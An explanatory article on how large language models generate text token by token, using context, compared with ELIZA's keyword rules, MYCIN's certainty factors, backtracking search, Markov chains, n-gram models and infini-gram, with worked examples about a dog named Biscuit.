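# How language models use context to choose the next token, compared with rule-based programs and Markov chains

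## Producing text one piece at a time: the basic ideas

A large language model is a computer program that writes by continuing text. It takes in everything written so far, calculates how likely each possible next piece is, adds one piece to the end, and repeats this with the longer text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Long before these models existed, some programs produced text by following rules written by programmers. Others used a Markov chain, which picks each word according to how often it followed the previous word or few words in some body of writing. Language models differ from both mainly in how much of the preceding text can affect the next word, and in how it does so.

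People who build and study these models often describe them as they would human writers, saying that the models plan ahead, abandon a bad approach, and correct their own mistakes. Whether these descriptions are accurate depends on what happens inside the network between one piece of text and the next, and the finished text is often unreliable evidence of that.

### Tokens and context

The pieces are tokens. A token can be anything from a single character to a whole word, as *If LLMs Would Just Look* (2024) explains, and punctuation marks count too. A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts up the text before the model receives it. Common English words usually get a token each, while rarer ones come apart into two or more, so a token averages roughly three-quarters of an English word, by the University of New Mexico's estimate. The full set of tokens that a model can read and write is its vocabulary.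 (The examples below treat every word as one token, which is close enough.)

The context is all the tokens that the model can read when it produces the next one. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a guide for developers who use the company's Claude models, counts the response as part of the context, so the first half of an answer affects the second. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, can hold a million tokens in its context. *The Great Gatsby* came to 72,000 tokens when Anthropic loaded the novel into an earlier model in 2023, so about fourteen copies would fit. However, Anthropic also warns that accuracy and recall get worse as the context fills up.

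In an example conversation, a user writes, "My dog Biscuit hates the rain." The assistant replies, "That sounds hard on both of you." The user then asks, "What should I buy him?"

A good answer needs two facts from the first message. Biscuit, the "him" in the question, is a dog, and he hates the rain. A waterproof coat is therefore a better suggestion than a wristwatch or a chew toy. Neither fact appears in the question or the reply just before it, so a program that used only the last few words would have to guess at a present for an unspecified male.

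The first message is still available because the developer's software sends it again. By default, according to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, each request to Claude includes the full conversation history. (A newer option, still in beta, lets Anthropic's servers hold the conversation briefly, so the developer sends only the new message.) The context usually starts with a system prompt, which contains instructions from the developer that the user doesn't see. A developer can also write the assistant's earlier turns by hand. "That sounds hard on both of you" would then enter the context in the same way, as more text to continue.

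### From probabilities to a sentence

Given a context, the model outputs a probability distribution over next tokens. It assigns every token in the vocabulary a number that is zero or greater, and the numbers add up to 1. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), illustrates this with the phrase "So long and thanks for" and an imaginary model with a four-word vocabulary. The model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08.

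The system then uses those probabilities to choose one token. The simplest rule is to always choose the most likely token, here "all". This rule produces the same text every time from the same context, and Jurafsky and Martin note that the text tends to be generic and repetitive. Most systems instead use sampling, drawing a token at random in proportion to its probability, so "all" would come up about 44 times in a hundred and "that" about eight. In practice, developers first adjust the probabilities so that very unlikely tokens are chosen less often. Because of sampling, the same model can give different answers to the same question.

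The chosen token goes at the end of the context, and the model runs again. This loop, called autoregressive generation, continues until the model produces a special end token or reaches a length limit. In the Biscuit example, the first token of the reply might be "A". The model then computes a new distribution for a context that ends in "What should I buy him?" followed by "A". The next token might be "waterproof", followed by "coat". Once a token is added, the loop does not change or remove it.

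An example in Anthropic's documentation shows a single step of the loop. The user asks for the Latin for "ant" and offers three lettered options. The developer writes the opening of the reply, "The answer is (", and limits the model to one token. Claude Opus 4.5 continued the sentence with "C", the correct letter. Anthropic's newer models reject requests that end in a half-written reply, but the example still shows how directly the reply so far affects the next token.

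### The probability of a whole text

A model that gives probabilities for single tokens also gives a probability for any whole text, by way of the chain rule:

P(x₁ … xₙ) = ∏ P(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

Here x₁ to xₙ are the tokens in order, the vertical bar means "given", and ∏ means the product of the terms for every position t from 1 to n. The probability of a text is the probability of its first token, times the probability of the second given the first, times the probability of the third given the first two, and so on to the end.

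Suppose the text so far is "Biscuit hates" and a very small model allows only five continuations, each two tokens long. The numbers are invented.

| Next token | Probability | Token after that | Probability given the one before | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.6 | rain | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| the | 0.6 | vet | 0.3 | 0.18 |
| the | 0.6 | cold | 0.2 | 0.12 |
| baths | 0.4 | (full stop) | 0.9 | 0.36 |
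| baths | 0.4 | and | 0.1 | 0.04 |

The products add up to 1, as they should, and sampling one token at a time produces each pair with a probability equal to its product. Taking the most likely token at every step instead produces "the" and then "rain", a pair with probability 0.30, and misses the most likely pair, "baths" and a full stop, which has probability 0.36.

The 0.6 for "the" is the sum of 0.30, 0.18 and 0.12, the probabilities of all the sequences that begin with "the". An accurate probability for the next token therefore already reflects what may come later. More generally, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, state that a next-token predictor can, in principle, reproduce any distribution over sequences of tokens, including that of a poet who picks the rhyme first and then writes a line to reach it. Writing one token at a time is thus compatible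 with planning, but it is not evidence of planning.

Sceptics reply that real predictors make errors, and that these errors accumulate. In Bachmann and Nagarajan's calculation, if each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one wrong token in 200 is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or more than 0.86. This assumes that there is a single right answer and that the model never recovers from an error. Whether models do recover is one of the points in dispute.

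### What the training objective leaves open

A language model gets its abilities by being trained to predict the next token. In the first and largest stage, pretraining, the model processes enormous amounts of text and at each position assigns a probability to the token that actually came next. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the example "I really like chocolate", where the model is given "I really like" and its penalty depends on the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The penalty is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, so a probability of 0.25 gives a penalty of about 1.39, and 0.5 gives about 0.69. Training adjusts the network's internal weights, billions of them in a large model, to reduce the average penalty. During pretraining, the model always predicts from the real preceding text rather than from its own earlier predictions, a practice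 called teacher forcing.

This objective has stayed "remarkably consistent across most major models"|

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, holds that the many other techniques in modern AI mostly make use of what is produced by training a "predictor" on a very large corpus (*Perplexity and Intelligence*, 2026).

After pretraining, developers train the model on instructions paired with good responses, and then use reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well. According to Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), reinforcement learning teaches models to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful assistants. After this stage, the model's probabilities are no longer a forecast of how a web document would continue. The model still writes one token at a time, but "next-token predictor" is now a less precise description of what it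 learned to do.

Even for pretraining alone, the objective scores only the output. Two networks that assign the same probabilities get the same score, however they calculate them, so the objective does not reveal which method a network uses. The blogger Scott Alexander makes this point in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026), using an example from Anthropic's research. To predict a line break in text of a fixed width, a model needs some way to track how many characters are already on the current line. Researchers found that Claude represents this count as a position along a coiled curve in a six-dimensional space and compares it with other quantities by a kind of rotation.

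Some writers argue that good prediction requires understanding. *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, gives the example of a transcript in which a student asks a physics professor a question. Predicting the professor's answer well would seem to require some knowledge of physics. This is a fair account of what excellent prediction might require, but it doesn't show how any particular model predicts such answers, or how well.

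Training can also fail to teach a model the method a task requires. Bachmann and Nagarajan built a simple puzzle in which several paths lead out from a starting point and only one reaches the goal. The first step requires looking ahead, but every later step only requires following the one available edge. Because training revealed the correct earlier steps, their models learned to follow edges but not to choose the right path. The training objective therefore neither rules out looking ahead nor guarantees it, so researchers have to test for it in each model and task.

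### Appearance and cause

Bachmann and Nagarajan name the shortcut in their puzzle after Clever Hans, a show horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof the right number of times. When its coach was present, no one could tell from the taps alone whether the horse was calculating or following cues. It was stopping at small, involuntary cues from the coach, and its answers were wrong when the coach was absent.

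Claims about language models have the same two layers. The first is what the text contains, which anyone can check by reading it. The second is what in the network produced the text, which takes an experiment to check, such as changing the network's internal numbers partway through and seeing whether the words change. Joshua Batson, a researcher at Anthropic, told VentureBeat that such work turns questions like "Are models planning?" into inquiries about "what's literally happening inside these systems".

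Anthropic wrote in March 2025 that Claude will "plan what it will say many words ahead", and cited its rhyming verse. A reader can confirm that the second line of a couplet ends on a rhyme that makes sense. Planning also requires that the network represented the rhyming word before the line began, and that this representation steered the words leading up to it. Without planning, a model might write a plausible line and pick whatever rhyme fits when it reaches the end. The same doubt arises with the Biscuit sentence. "A waterproof coat" starts with "A", where "an insulated coat" would need "An". The model could have produced the same sentence by choosing the coat first and then the matching article, or by choosing "A" first, which narrowed what could follow.

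Backtracking might look like this: "An umbrella. Wait, a dog can't hold an umbrella. A waterproof coat." On the page, one suggestion gives way to another, although the umbrella stays in the context and the model reads it when producing everything after it. OpenAI made a causal claim in September 2024 about o1, a model that writes out a long working before it answers. It said that o1 learns "to try a different approach when the current one isn't working". For that to hold, something in the network must register that the current approach is failing, and the change of course must depend on it. The rival explanation is that training made "Wait" a likely word at such points, whether or not the previous step was any good. (A separate program can also check a model's output, delete a bad step and run the model again. In that case the deleting is the other program's doing.)

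OpenAI also wrote that o1 learns to "recognize and correct its mistakes", but a model can replace a wrong answer with a right one without recognizing the mistake. Suppose a model answers a certain kind of question correctly 60% of the time and, when the user asks it to try again, generates a new answer the same way. Out of 100 questions, it gets 40 wrong at first, and its second attempt corrects 24 of those. It also replaces 24 of its 60 right answers with wrong ones. Anyone who looked only at the questions it first got wrong would count 24 corrections, even though its accuracy stayed at 60%.

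## Rule-based programs: pattern matching and expert systems

Hand-written rules make it much easier to find out why a program produced a sentence. Anyone with a copy of the rules can apply them on paper and see where each word came from. Two well-known rule-based programs are ELIZA, a conversation program from 1966, and MYCIN, a medical advice program from the 1970s.

### ELIZA

Joseph Weizenbaum's *ELIZA* (1966) describes a program at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that held typed conversations. Its rules were in a separate file, called a script, and the best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist. Weizenbaum chose this role because a therapist can say "Tell me about boats" without seeming ignorant of boats, so the program needed almost no facts about the world.

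ELIZA first scans the user's line from left to right and looks up each word in a list of keywords. As it scans, it swaps pronouns, so "my" becomes "your", "me" becomes "you" and "you" becomes "I". When it reaches a comma or full stop, it deletes everything that follows if it has already found a keyword, and everything so far if it hasn't. Given "Well, my boyfriend made me come here", it deletes "Well" and replies "Your boyfriend made you come here".

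Each keyword has a rank, which is zero unless the script gives another number. A keyword that outranks all the earlier ones goes to the top of a list called the keystack, and any other goes to the bottom. ELIZA then uses the top keyword to form its reply. In Weizenbaum's example, the user types "I know everybody laughed at me". A reply based on "I" might be "You say you know everybody laughed at you". "Everybody" has a higher rank, so ELIZA can instead output a question about who in particular the user is thinking of.

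Each keyword has its own patterns, or decomposition rules, which cut the line into numbered parts. In a pattern, 0 stands for any number of words, including none, and any other number stands for exactly that many words. The pronoun swap changes "It seems that you hate me" to "It seems that I hate you". The pattern (0 I 0 YOU) then cuts this into "It seems that", "I", "hate" and "you".

Each pattern comes with a set of templates, or reassembly rules. The template (WHY DO YOU THINK I 3 YOU) inserts part 3 into a stock phrase and gives "Why do you think I hate you". ELIZA uses the templates in turn, so the next line that fits this pattern gets a different reply. The script can also contain the instruction NEWKEY in place of a template. ELIZA then drops the current keyword and starts again with the next one on the keystack.

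ELIZA normally discards each line after answering it, but it keeps a small memory queue. When "my" is the highest-ranking keyword in a line, the program uses one of four templates, picked at random, to turn the line into an extra reply, which it stores. If a later line contains no keywords, ELIZA may print the oldest stored reply. Otherwise it prints a stock remark such as "Please go on". In Weizenbaum's published conversation, the user types the single word "Bullies", and ELIZA prints a question about whether that has anything to do with "the fact that your boyfriend made you come here". The user had mentioned the boyfriend twelve lines earlier.

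The Biscuit conversation can be traced by hand through the published DOCTOR script. "My dog Biscuit hates the rain" contains one keyword, "my", with rank 2. The keyword's first pattern requires a family word such as "mother", so it doesn't match. The second pattern, (0 YOUR 0), matches, and part 3 of the match is "dog Biscuit hates the rain". The first template is (YOUR 3), so ELIZA replies, "Your dog Biscuit hates the rain". It also stores a line for later, perhaps "Earlier you said your dog Biscuit hates the rain".

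The user then types "What should I buy him", without a question mark because typing one on MIT's system deleted the line. "What" and "I" both have rank 0, so "what" stays on top because it came first. Its only pattern, (0), fits any line, and its first template gives the reply "Why do you ask". "What is the capital of France" would have received the same reply. Nothing in the script connects "him" with Biscuit, or rain with a coat.

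Suppose the user now types "A raincoat". This line has no keywords, so ELIZA may print the stored reply, "Earlier you said your dog Biscuit hates the rain". It could have printed the same reply after "Tuesday", which also has no keywords, so the reply is not evidence that the program connected raincoats with rain.

Changing a rule and running the program again can confirm such an explanation. *ELIZA Reanimated* (Lane, Hay and colleagues, 2025) describes the restoration of an early version of ELIZA from a printout in Weizenbaum's archives. The researchers added the keyword "hi" and a template that answered "Goodbye", then typed "hi to all my friends". The program replied "Your friends", because "my" had the higher rank. They raised the rank of "hi" to 9, typed the same line, and got "Goodbye to all your friends".

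### MYCIN

MYCIN advised doctors on which bacteria were probably causing an infection and which antibiotics to give. Researchers at Stanford University built it as an expert system, a program that draws conclusions by applying hand-written if-then rules to stored facts. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* divides such a program into a knowledge base, which contains the rules and facts, and an inference engine, which uses them to draw conclusions.

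MYCIN's Rule 37 has four conditions. Three are laboratory findings: the organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test), is rod-shaped, and can grow with or without oxygen. The fourth is that the patient did not catch the infection in hospital. If all four hold, there is strong evidence that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, the family that includes *E. coli*.

MYCIN selects rules to try by backward chaining, starting from a goal and working back to the facts needed to reach it. *The Structure of the MYCIN System*, by van Melle, describes the procedure. The program retrieves every rule whose conclusion bears on the goal and checks each rule's conditions. If a condition depends on an unknown fact, finding that fact becomes a new goal, with its own rules. When the rules can't supply the fact, MYCIN prompts the doctor for it, and if the doctor doesn't know, the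 program ignores the rule that needed the fact.

Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, give an example. The goal is to identify an organism. Rule 3 could help but needs the organism's family, so the family becomes a goal. Rule 37 could establish the family but needs to know where the patient caught the infection. No rule covers that, so MYCIN asks the doctor. (Forward chaining runs the other way, from the known facts to whatever conclusions follow.)

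Most medical rules are uncertain, so MYCIN attaches a certainty factor to each fact and to most rules, from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). To get the factor for a rule's conclusion, MYCIN multiplies the rule's factor by the lowest factor among its conditions. Rule 37 has a factor of 0.8. In Scott and colleagues' example, the finding that the organism can grow with or without oxygen also has a factor of 0.8, and the other laboratory findings are certain. If the doctor answers that the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, the conclusion gets a factor of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

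When two rules bear on the same conclusion, with factors X and Y, MYCIN combines them as follows:

- If both are positive, the result is X + Y(1 − X).
- If one is positive and the other negative, it is (X + Y) / (1 − min(|X|, |Y|)).
- If both are negative, MYCIN drops the minus signs, uses the first formula, and makes the result negative.

Suppose a second rule supports the same family with a factor of 0.5. The combined factor is 0.64 + 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.82, because the second rule adds half of the remaining difference between 0.64 and 1. If a third rule counts against the family with a factor of −0.4, the combined factor falls to (0.82 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.4) = 0.70.

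MYCIN's formula for combining positive and negative certainty factors dates from about 1977. Before then, *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* explains, MYCIN subtracted the evidence against a conclusion from the evidence for it. Eight or nine supporting rules could bring a factor to 0.999, and a single opposing rule of 0.8 would then cut it to 0.199, just under the 0.2 threshold below which MYCIN treated a conclusion as unknown. The revised formula gives more than 0.99 for the same evidence.

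The recommended treatment usually stayed the same when the numbers were less exact. In 1979 two members of the project, Bill Clancey and Greg Cooper, rounded the factors in all the rules to coarser scales and reran ten cases. Even when they allowed only 0, 0.5, 1 and the matching negative values, the treatment changed in only three cases, although the list of suspected organisms changed in nine.

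A doctor can also question MYCIN. When the program prompts for where the patient caught the infection, the doctor can type WHY. MYCIN then displays Rule 37, showing which conditions are already established and which one it is still checking, and states that the answer will help determine the organism's family. Typing WHY again displays Rule 3, which uses the family to identify the organism. The doctor can type HOW to see where an established fact came from. For the organism's use of oxygen, MYCIN cites Rule 27. For the staining result, it displays "You said so" and the number of the question.

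These answers come from a record that MYCIN builds as it runs. For each goal, the record lists the questions asked and the rules tried, whether each rule succeeded, and if not, why it failed. MYCIN can therefore also explain what it did not do. In one of van Melle's examples, the user asks why MYCIN ruled out streptococcus. MYCIN replies that Rule 33 could have identified the organism as streptococcus, but the rule requires a round organism. This one was already known not to be round, so MYCIN never tried the rule.

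MYCIN's knowledge base grew from 200 rules in 1975 to about 500. The program performed very well within its specialty. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, by Yu, Fagan and colleagues, compared the program's prescriptions for ten difficult meningitis cases with those of five Stanford infectious disease specialists, three less senior doctors and students, and the doctors who had treated the patients. Eight outside experts rated the prescriptions without knowing who had written them, or that one of the prescribers was a computer program. They judged 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable. The five specialists averaged 55.5%, and the best of them scored 62.5%.

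Ten cases is a small sample, and the experts often disagreed with one another. In one case, four of them chose penicillin alone, as MYCIN did. The other four wanted to add a second drug and rated MYCIN's choice unacceptable. The study also tested MYCIN only on written case summaries. Yu and colleagues did not establish whether doctors would accept the program or whether it would improve patients' care.

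### Backtracking in a search

In classical AI, backtracking is a method of searching through a series of choices. When no option works, the program undoes its latest choice and tries the next option. If no options are left, it goes back one choice further.

Suppose a program has to buy Biscuit a coat, boots and treats, in that order, for no more than $25. Coats cost $20 or $12, boots $10 or $8, and treats $6 or $3. The program tries the options for each item in the order listed.

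| Action | Result | Total after the action |
|---|---|---|
| Add the $20 coat | Within budget | $20 |
| Try the $10 boots | $30 is too much, so remove them | $20 |
| Try the $8 boots | $28 is too much, so remove them | $20 |
| No boots left to try | Remove the $20 coat | $0 |
| Add the $12 coat | Within budget | $12 |
| Add the $10 boots | Within budget | $22 |
| Try the $6 treats | $28 is too much, so remove them | $22 |
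| Add the $3 treats | Within budget, so stop | $25 |

After the program removes the $20 coat, the basket and the total are as they were at the start. Its only record of the failed attempt is a note not to try that coat again. When a language model writes "Wait" and changes course, the abandoned words stay in its context.

ELIZA's NEWKEY resembles a simple form of backtracking because it gives up on one keyword and tries the next. MYCIN also moves on when a rule fails, but it keeps the conclusions of every rule that succeeds and combines their certainty factors. Evidence against a conclusion therefore lowers its certainty factor without undoing an earlier step.

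In all these programs, the goals, rules and abandoned choices are explicit data that a person can print and read. The table shows where the shopping program backtracked. MYCIN's trace shows that the goal of identifying an organism led to its question about the hospital. If "planning" means setting a goal and working out the steps towards it, anyone can read the trace to check whether MYCIN planned. A language model produces no such record as it writes, and any explanation it generates of how it reached an answer may be wrong.

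MYCIN's trace can show that Rule 37 led to a conclusion, but not why the rule is medically sound. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* points out that justifying such a rule requires the underlying model of the disease. Making that model and the strategy behind the rules explicit would also make the system easier to modify.

### Why rules failed in open conversation

Weizenbaum (1967) argued in *Contextual Understanding by Computers* that how much a program needs to understand depends on the purpose of the conversation. DOCTOR only had to keep the user talking, but a program that helps someone choose a present for a dog needs to know about dogs, weather and clothing, as well as whatever the user mentions next.

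Writing all this down as rules takes a lot of work. For MYCIN, a medical expert usually stated each piece of knowledge in English and a programmer turned it into code. Van Melle reports that expressing medical knowledge as rules was itself difficult. Victor Yu, who developed the meningitis rules, often had trouble choosing certainty factors and predicting their effects. Those 500 rules dealt mainly with two kinds of infection, whereas an open conversation can turn to any subject.

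Rules are also brittle, meaning they fail on inputs their writers did not foresee. A new rule might suggest a coat whenever a user writes that a dog "hates the rain", but it would miss "Biscuit won't go out when it's wet". When Lane and colleagues typed "your spoon is too big", the restored ELIZA replied, "What about your own spoon is too big", because the template was designed for a noun and was filled with most of a sentence. The line "you are 999 today" crashed the program because of a bug in how it handled numbers. MYCIN's question-answering program used a dictionary of about 1,400 words and some 50 patterns. Scott and colleagues explain that users asking about a particular case had to name the object explicitly, as in "ORGANISM-1". A question about "him" would not have worked.

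Fixed rules also cannot easily adjust a word's importance to its context. In the DOCTOR script, "name" has rank 15 and "my" has rank 2, so "name" takes priority. If a user types "My dog's name is Biscuit and he is terrified of thunder", ELIZA replies, "I am not interested in names". The dog's fear of thunder has no effect on the reply, however much it matters to the user.

Certainty factors let MYCIN weigh evidence by degrees, but each rule's factor stays the same whatever else is true of the patient. In a 1976 message to his colleagues, Clancey doubted that anyone could give facts a weight "that is independent of the entire context". For example, two findings might each suggest a fungal infection but make no sense together, and a doctor would want to know why both were present. MYCIN would add up the evidence unless someone had written a rule for that combination.

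Weizenbaum had identified a similar problem in ELIZA. He wrote that the real test of understanding is whether a listener can draw valid conclusions from what it is told. To do this, a program would at least have to store selected parts of its input, and he thought much of the difficulty was in choosing which parts.

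## Markov chains and n-gram models

Markov chains and n-gram models choose words by counting, without hand-written rules. To continue "buy him", the program looks up which words came after "buy him" in a large body of text, and how often each one did. Critics sometimes call modern language models nothing more than very large Markov chains.

### From Markov's vowels to Shannon's words

In 1913 the Russian mathematician A. A. Markov presented an early count of this kind, done by hand on the first 20,000 letters of Alexander Pushkin's verse novel *Eugene Onegin*. *First Links in the Markov Chain* (Hayes, 2013) traces the work to a dispute with another mathematician, Pavel Nekrasov, about the law of large numbers, by which the average of many trials settles towards a fixed value. Nekrasov thought the law held only for independent events. Crime statistics followed it, so he concluded that crimes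 were independent acts of free will. Markov proved that the law also holds for many sequences in which each event depends on the one before.

Markov studied the sequence of letters in a poem, leaving out the spaces and punctuation and sorting the letters into vowels and consonants. He found 8,638 vowels, about 43% of the total. If each letter were independent of its neighbour, the text should contain about 3,731 pairs of adjacent vowels, but Markov counted only 1,104. The chance of a vowel was about 13% after another vowel (1,104 in 8,638) and about 66% after a consonant.

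These probabilities define a small Markov chain. A Markov chain has a set of states, here "vowel" and "consonant", and a probability of moving from each state to each state. It also has the Markov property:

P(Xₜ₊₁ | Xₜ, Xₜ₋₁, …, X₁) = P(Xₜ₊₁ | Xₜ)

Here Xₜ is the state at step t. The equation means that once you know the current state, knowing the earlier ones doesn't improve your prediction of the next. Hayes gives the example of Monopoly, where the chance of landing on a square depends on where your token is now and not on how it got there.

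A state can include some history, however. Suppose a weather model has three states, sunny, cloudy and rainy, and you want tomorrow's weather to depend on yesterday's as well as today's. You can make each state the weather on two consecutive days, such as "rainy then sunny". The model is still a Markov chain, but it now has nine states, and each extra day of history multiplies the number of states by three.

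Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, used the same idea to produce imitation English. When each letter depended on the previous two, his samples contained strings such as "IN NO IST LAT WHEY CRATICT FROURE BIRS". He then used whole words instead of letters, with each word depending only on the one before, and the result began "THE HEAD AND IN FRONTAL ATTACK ON AN ENGLISH WRITER".

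Shannon noticed that the samples made reasonable sense over about twice the range that the process took into account. He pointed out that the ten words "attack on an English writer that the character of this" could easily appear in a real sentence. Each word in the sample was chosen using only the word before it, so a phrase can look as if it was planned as a whole when it was not.

### A model built from four sentences

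Shannon's process is an n-gram model, which predicts the next word from the previous n−1 words. With n = 2 it is a bigram model and uses one previous word. With n = 3 it is a trigram model and uses two. The probabilities come from counts:

P(w | h) = count(h w) / count(h)

Here h is the history, meaning the previous n−1 words, and w is a possible next word. Suppose that the entire body of text, or corpus, is this:

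- My dad wants a watch.
- I will buy him a watch.
- My dog hates the rain.
- My dog wants a coat.

"My" occurs three times, twice before "dog" and once before "dad", so the model gives "dog" a probability of 2/3 after "my". The table lists every case with more than one possible next word.

| Previous word | Possible next words |
|---|---|
| (start of sentence) | my 3/4, I 1/4 |
| my | dog 2/3, dad 1/3 |
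| dog | hates 1/2, wants 1/2 |
| a | watch 2/3, coat 1/3 |

To generate a sentence, the program draws a first word, finds that word's row, draws the next word, and continues until it draws a full stop. It might produce "My dog wants a watch", which is not in the corpus. The probability of this sentence is 3/4 × 2/3 × 1/2 × 1 × 2/3 × 1 = 1/6. "My dog wants a coat", which is in the corpus, has a probability of 1/12, because "watch" follows "a" more often than "coat" does. The model can produce seven sentences, three of which are not in the corpus.

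Suppose the Biscuit conversation has reached "What should I buy him", without the question mark, as in the ELIZA example. After "him", the bigram model always produces "a", and then produces "watch" two times out of three. A trigram model does worse. It always produces "watch" after "him a", because no other word follows that pair in this corpus. Replacing "dog" with "nephew" in the user's first message, or deleting that message, would make no difference to either model. An n-gram model would need an n of at least 21, counting punctuation marks, for its history to include "dog" when it chooses the first word of its reply.

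### Why n stays small

A larger corpus would help, but the number of possible sequences grows much faster than any corpus can. With a vocabulary of V words, there are Vⁿ possible sequences of n words. If V is 50,000, there are 2.5 billion possible pairs, 125 trillion possible triples and about 3 × 10²³ possible sequences of five. Most of these are nonsense, but many are good English that nobody has written down. This shortage of examples is called sparsity. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) puts the largest realistic value of n at 4 or 5. It also illustrates how a short history loses context with the phrase "London is the biggest city in", where a trigram model uses only "city in" to predict the next word.

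Sparsity causes trouble even for small n. "My dad hates the rain" is a sensible sentence, but "dad hates" never occurs in the four-sentence corpus, so the bigram model gives it a probability of zero. Because the probability of a text is a product, one missing pair makes the whole sentence impossible. Smoothing fixes this by moving some probability from sequences in the corpus to sequences that are missing from it. A simple version adds a small number λ to every count:

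P(w | h) = (count(h w) + λ) / (count(h) + λV)

The toy corpus has a vocabulary of 15 tokens, including the full stop. With λ = 0.1, the probability of "wants" after "dad" falls from 1 to 1.1/2.5, or 0.44, and each of the other 14 tokens gets 0.04. "My dad hates" is now possible, but "my dad coat" is just as likely, because the formula treats all missing pairs alike.

Back-off uses a shorter history when the longer one has no examples. For example, a trigram model with no counts for "dad hates" drops "dad" and uses the counts for "hates" to choose "the". If the model backs off for some next words and not for others, the probabilities no longer add up to 1, so the model also has to apply a discount.

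### Infini-gram

In *Infini-gram*, Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) tested how well counting could predict the next word with modern amounts of text and no limit on n. Their model finds the longest ending of the current text that occurs anywhere in the corpus and predicts from the words that followed it there. It backs off to a shorter history only when the longer one never occurs, so all the next-word probabilities come from a single history and add up to 1 without a discount.

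An ordinary table of counts would be too large for this, since even with n fixed at 5, it would take up 28 terabytes for 1.4 trillion tokens. Liu and colleagues instead stored the text itself with a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. All occurrences of a phrase sit next to each other, so the program can count them by finding the first and the last. This takes about 20 milliseconds, however long the phrase is. The team built these indexes for corpora totalling 5 trillion tokens.

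The main accuracy test used a corpus of 360 billion tokens, with documents removed if they overlapped too much with the test texts. A prediction counted as correct if the model gave the real next token a probability above 0.5. The unlimited model was correct for 47% of tokens, against 29% for a 5-gram model. When it found a match of at least 15 tokens, it was correct more than three-quarters of the time, but such long matches were unusual. For a typical token, the longest match was six tokens.

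The model was good at finishing long words, common phrases and names, such as "Trinity College" after "educated at Tr". It was worse at recalling facts, such as which name should come next when no part of the name had appeared yet. Liu and colleagues also averaged its probabilities with those of neural networks, which improved the networks' predictions. Averaging lowered the perplexity of Llama 2 70B, a large Meta model from 2023, from 4.65 to 3.95. A perplexity of 4 means that a model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely tokens.

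Liu and colleagues found that when the unlimited model was used to write new text, it sometimes predicted completely irrelevant tokens, which sent the text off course. They also found that mixing it with a neural network could make open-ended writing worse. One possible reason is that the longest match can leave out relevant context. In the Biscuit conversation, somebody has probably written "What should I buy him?" before, most likely about a boyfriend or a father, but probably not after the same two messages about Biscuit. The longest match would therefore leave out the dog, even though the model has no fixed limit on its history. To use the first message, a program has to draw information from a context it has never encountered.

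A recurrent neural network processes one token at a time and outputs a prediction together with a description of the tokens so far (*Generative Linguistics, Large Language Models, and the Social Nature of Scientific Success*, 2025). This description, called the network's state, is a fixed-length list of numbers that the network recalculates after every token. A word from much earlier in the text can in principle still affect the state, which is impossible with a fixed window. But the state has to describe a thousand words in the same space as ten, and each new word changes it. Mikhaylovskiy and Churilov (2023), in *Autocorrelations Decay in Texts and Applicability Limits of Language Models*, report that even LSTMs, a type of recurrent network designed to keep information for longer, in practice behave much like Markov models and use only a limited stretch of context.

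### Is a language model just a Markov chain?

In one sense, yes. Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, show that any model that writes one token at a time from a context of limited length is equivalent to a Markov chain. Their construction is a much larger version of the weather model with two-day states:

1. Let the vocabulary have T tokens and let the context hold at most K. Every possible sequence of 1 to K tokens is a state.
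2. From each state, the chain can move only to a state made by adding one token at the end. If the sequence already has K tokens, the chain also deletes the first one.
3. The probability of each move is the probability that the model gives to the added token. Every other move has a probability of zero.

The current state contains everything the model reads, so the next state can't depend on anything else. The chain therefore has the Markov property.

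With a vocabulary of T tokens and a context of up to K tokens, the chain has T + T² + … + Tᴷ states. If the vocabulary is 0 and 1 and the context holds up to three tokens, there are 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 states. From "10" the chain can move to "100" or "101". Because "101" fills the context, the next move drops its first digit and leads to "010" or "011". A table of the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state or itself has 14 × 14 = 196 entries, and 28 of them, two in each row, can be above zero. Zekri and colleagues trained a tiny GPT-like network on a string of 40 binary digits and filled in the table by giving the network each context in turn.

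For a real language model, no computer could store such a table, and no corpus could provide the counts to fill it. GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, had a context of 2,048 tokens. Zekri and colleagues estimate that its table would have about 10⁹⁶³² nonzero entries. Its training text had about 5 × 10¹¹ tokens. A language model instead uses its weights to calculate only the row for the context it has been given.

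A neural network uses the same weights for every context, so training on one context also affects its predictions for others. An n-gram model keeps separate counts for "my dog hates the rain" and "our puppy can't stand wet weather", so examples of one don't affect its predictions for the other. A neural network can convert both into similar lists of numbers and so make similar predictions. Zekri and colleagues calculated how much text each method needs to estimate the probabilities to a given accuracy. For counting, this grows in proportion to Tᴷ. Their bound for a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, grows only in proportion to T if the network fits its training text perfectly.

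Having a finite number of states also does little to distinguish language models from other programs. *Computability of Agentic Systems* (2026) proves that a language model with a finite context is equivalent to a finite state machine, a device that moves between a fixed number of states according to its input. But any computer with a finite memory is also a finite state machine, whether it is running a language model, MYCIN or a chess program. The blog post *Transformers as Markov processes* also concludes that GPT models are finite-state Markov processes, but leaves open whether this limits them in any relevant way.

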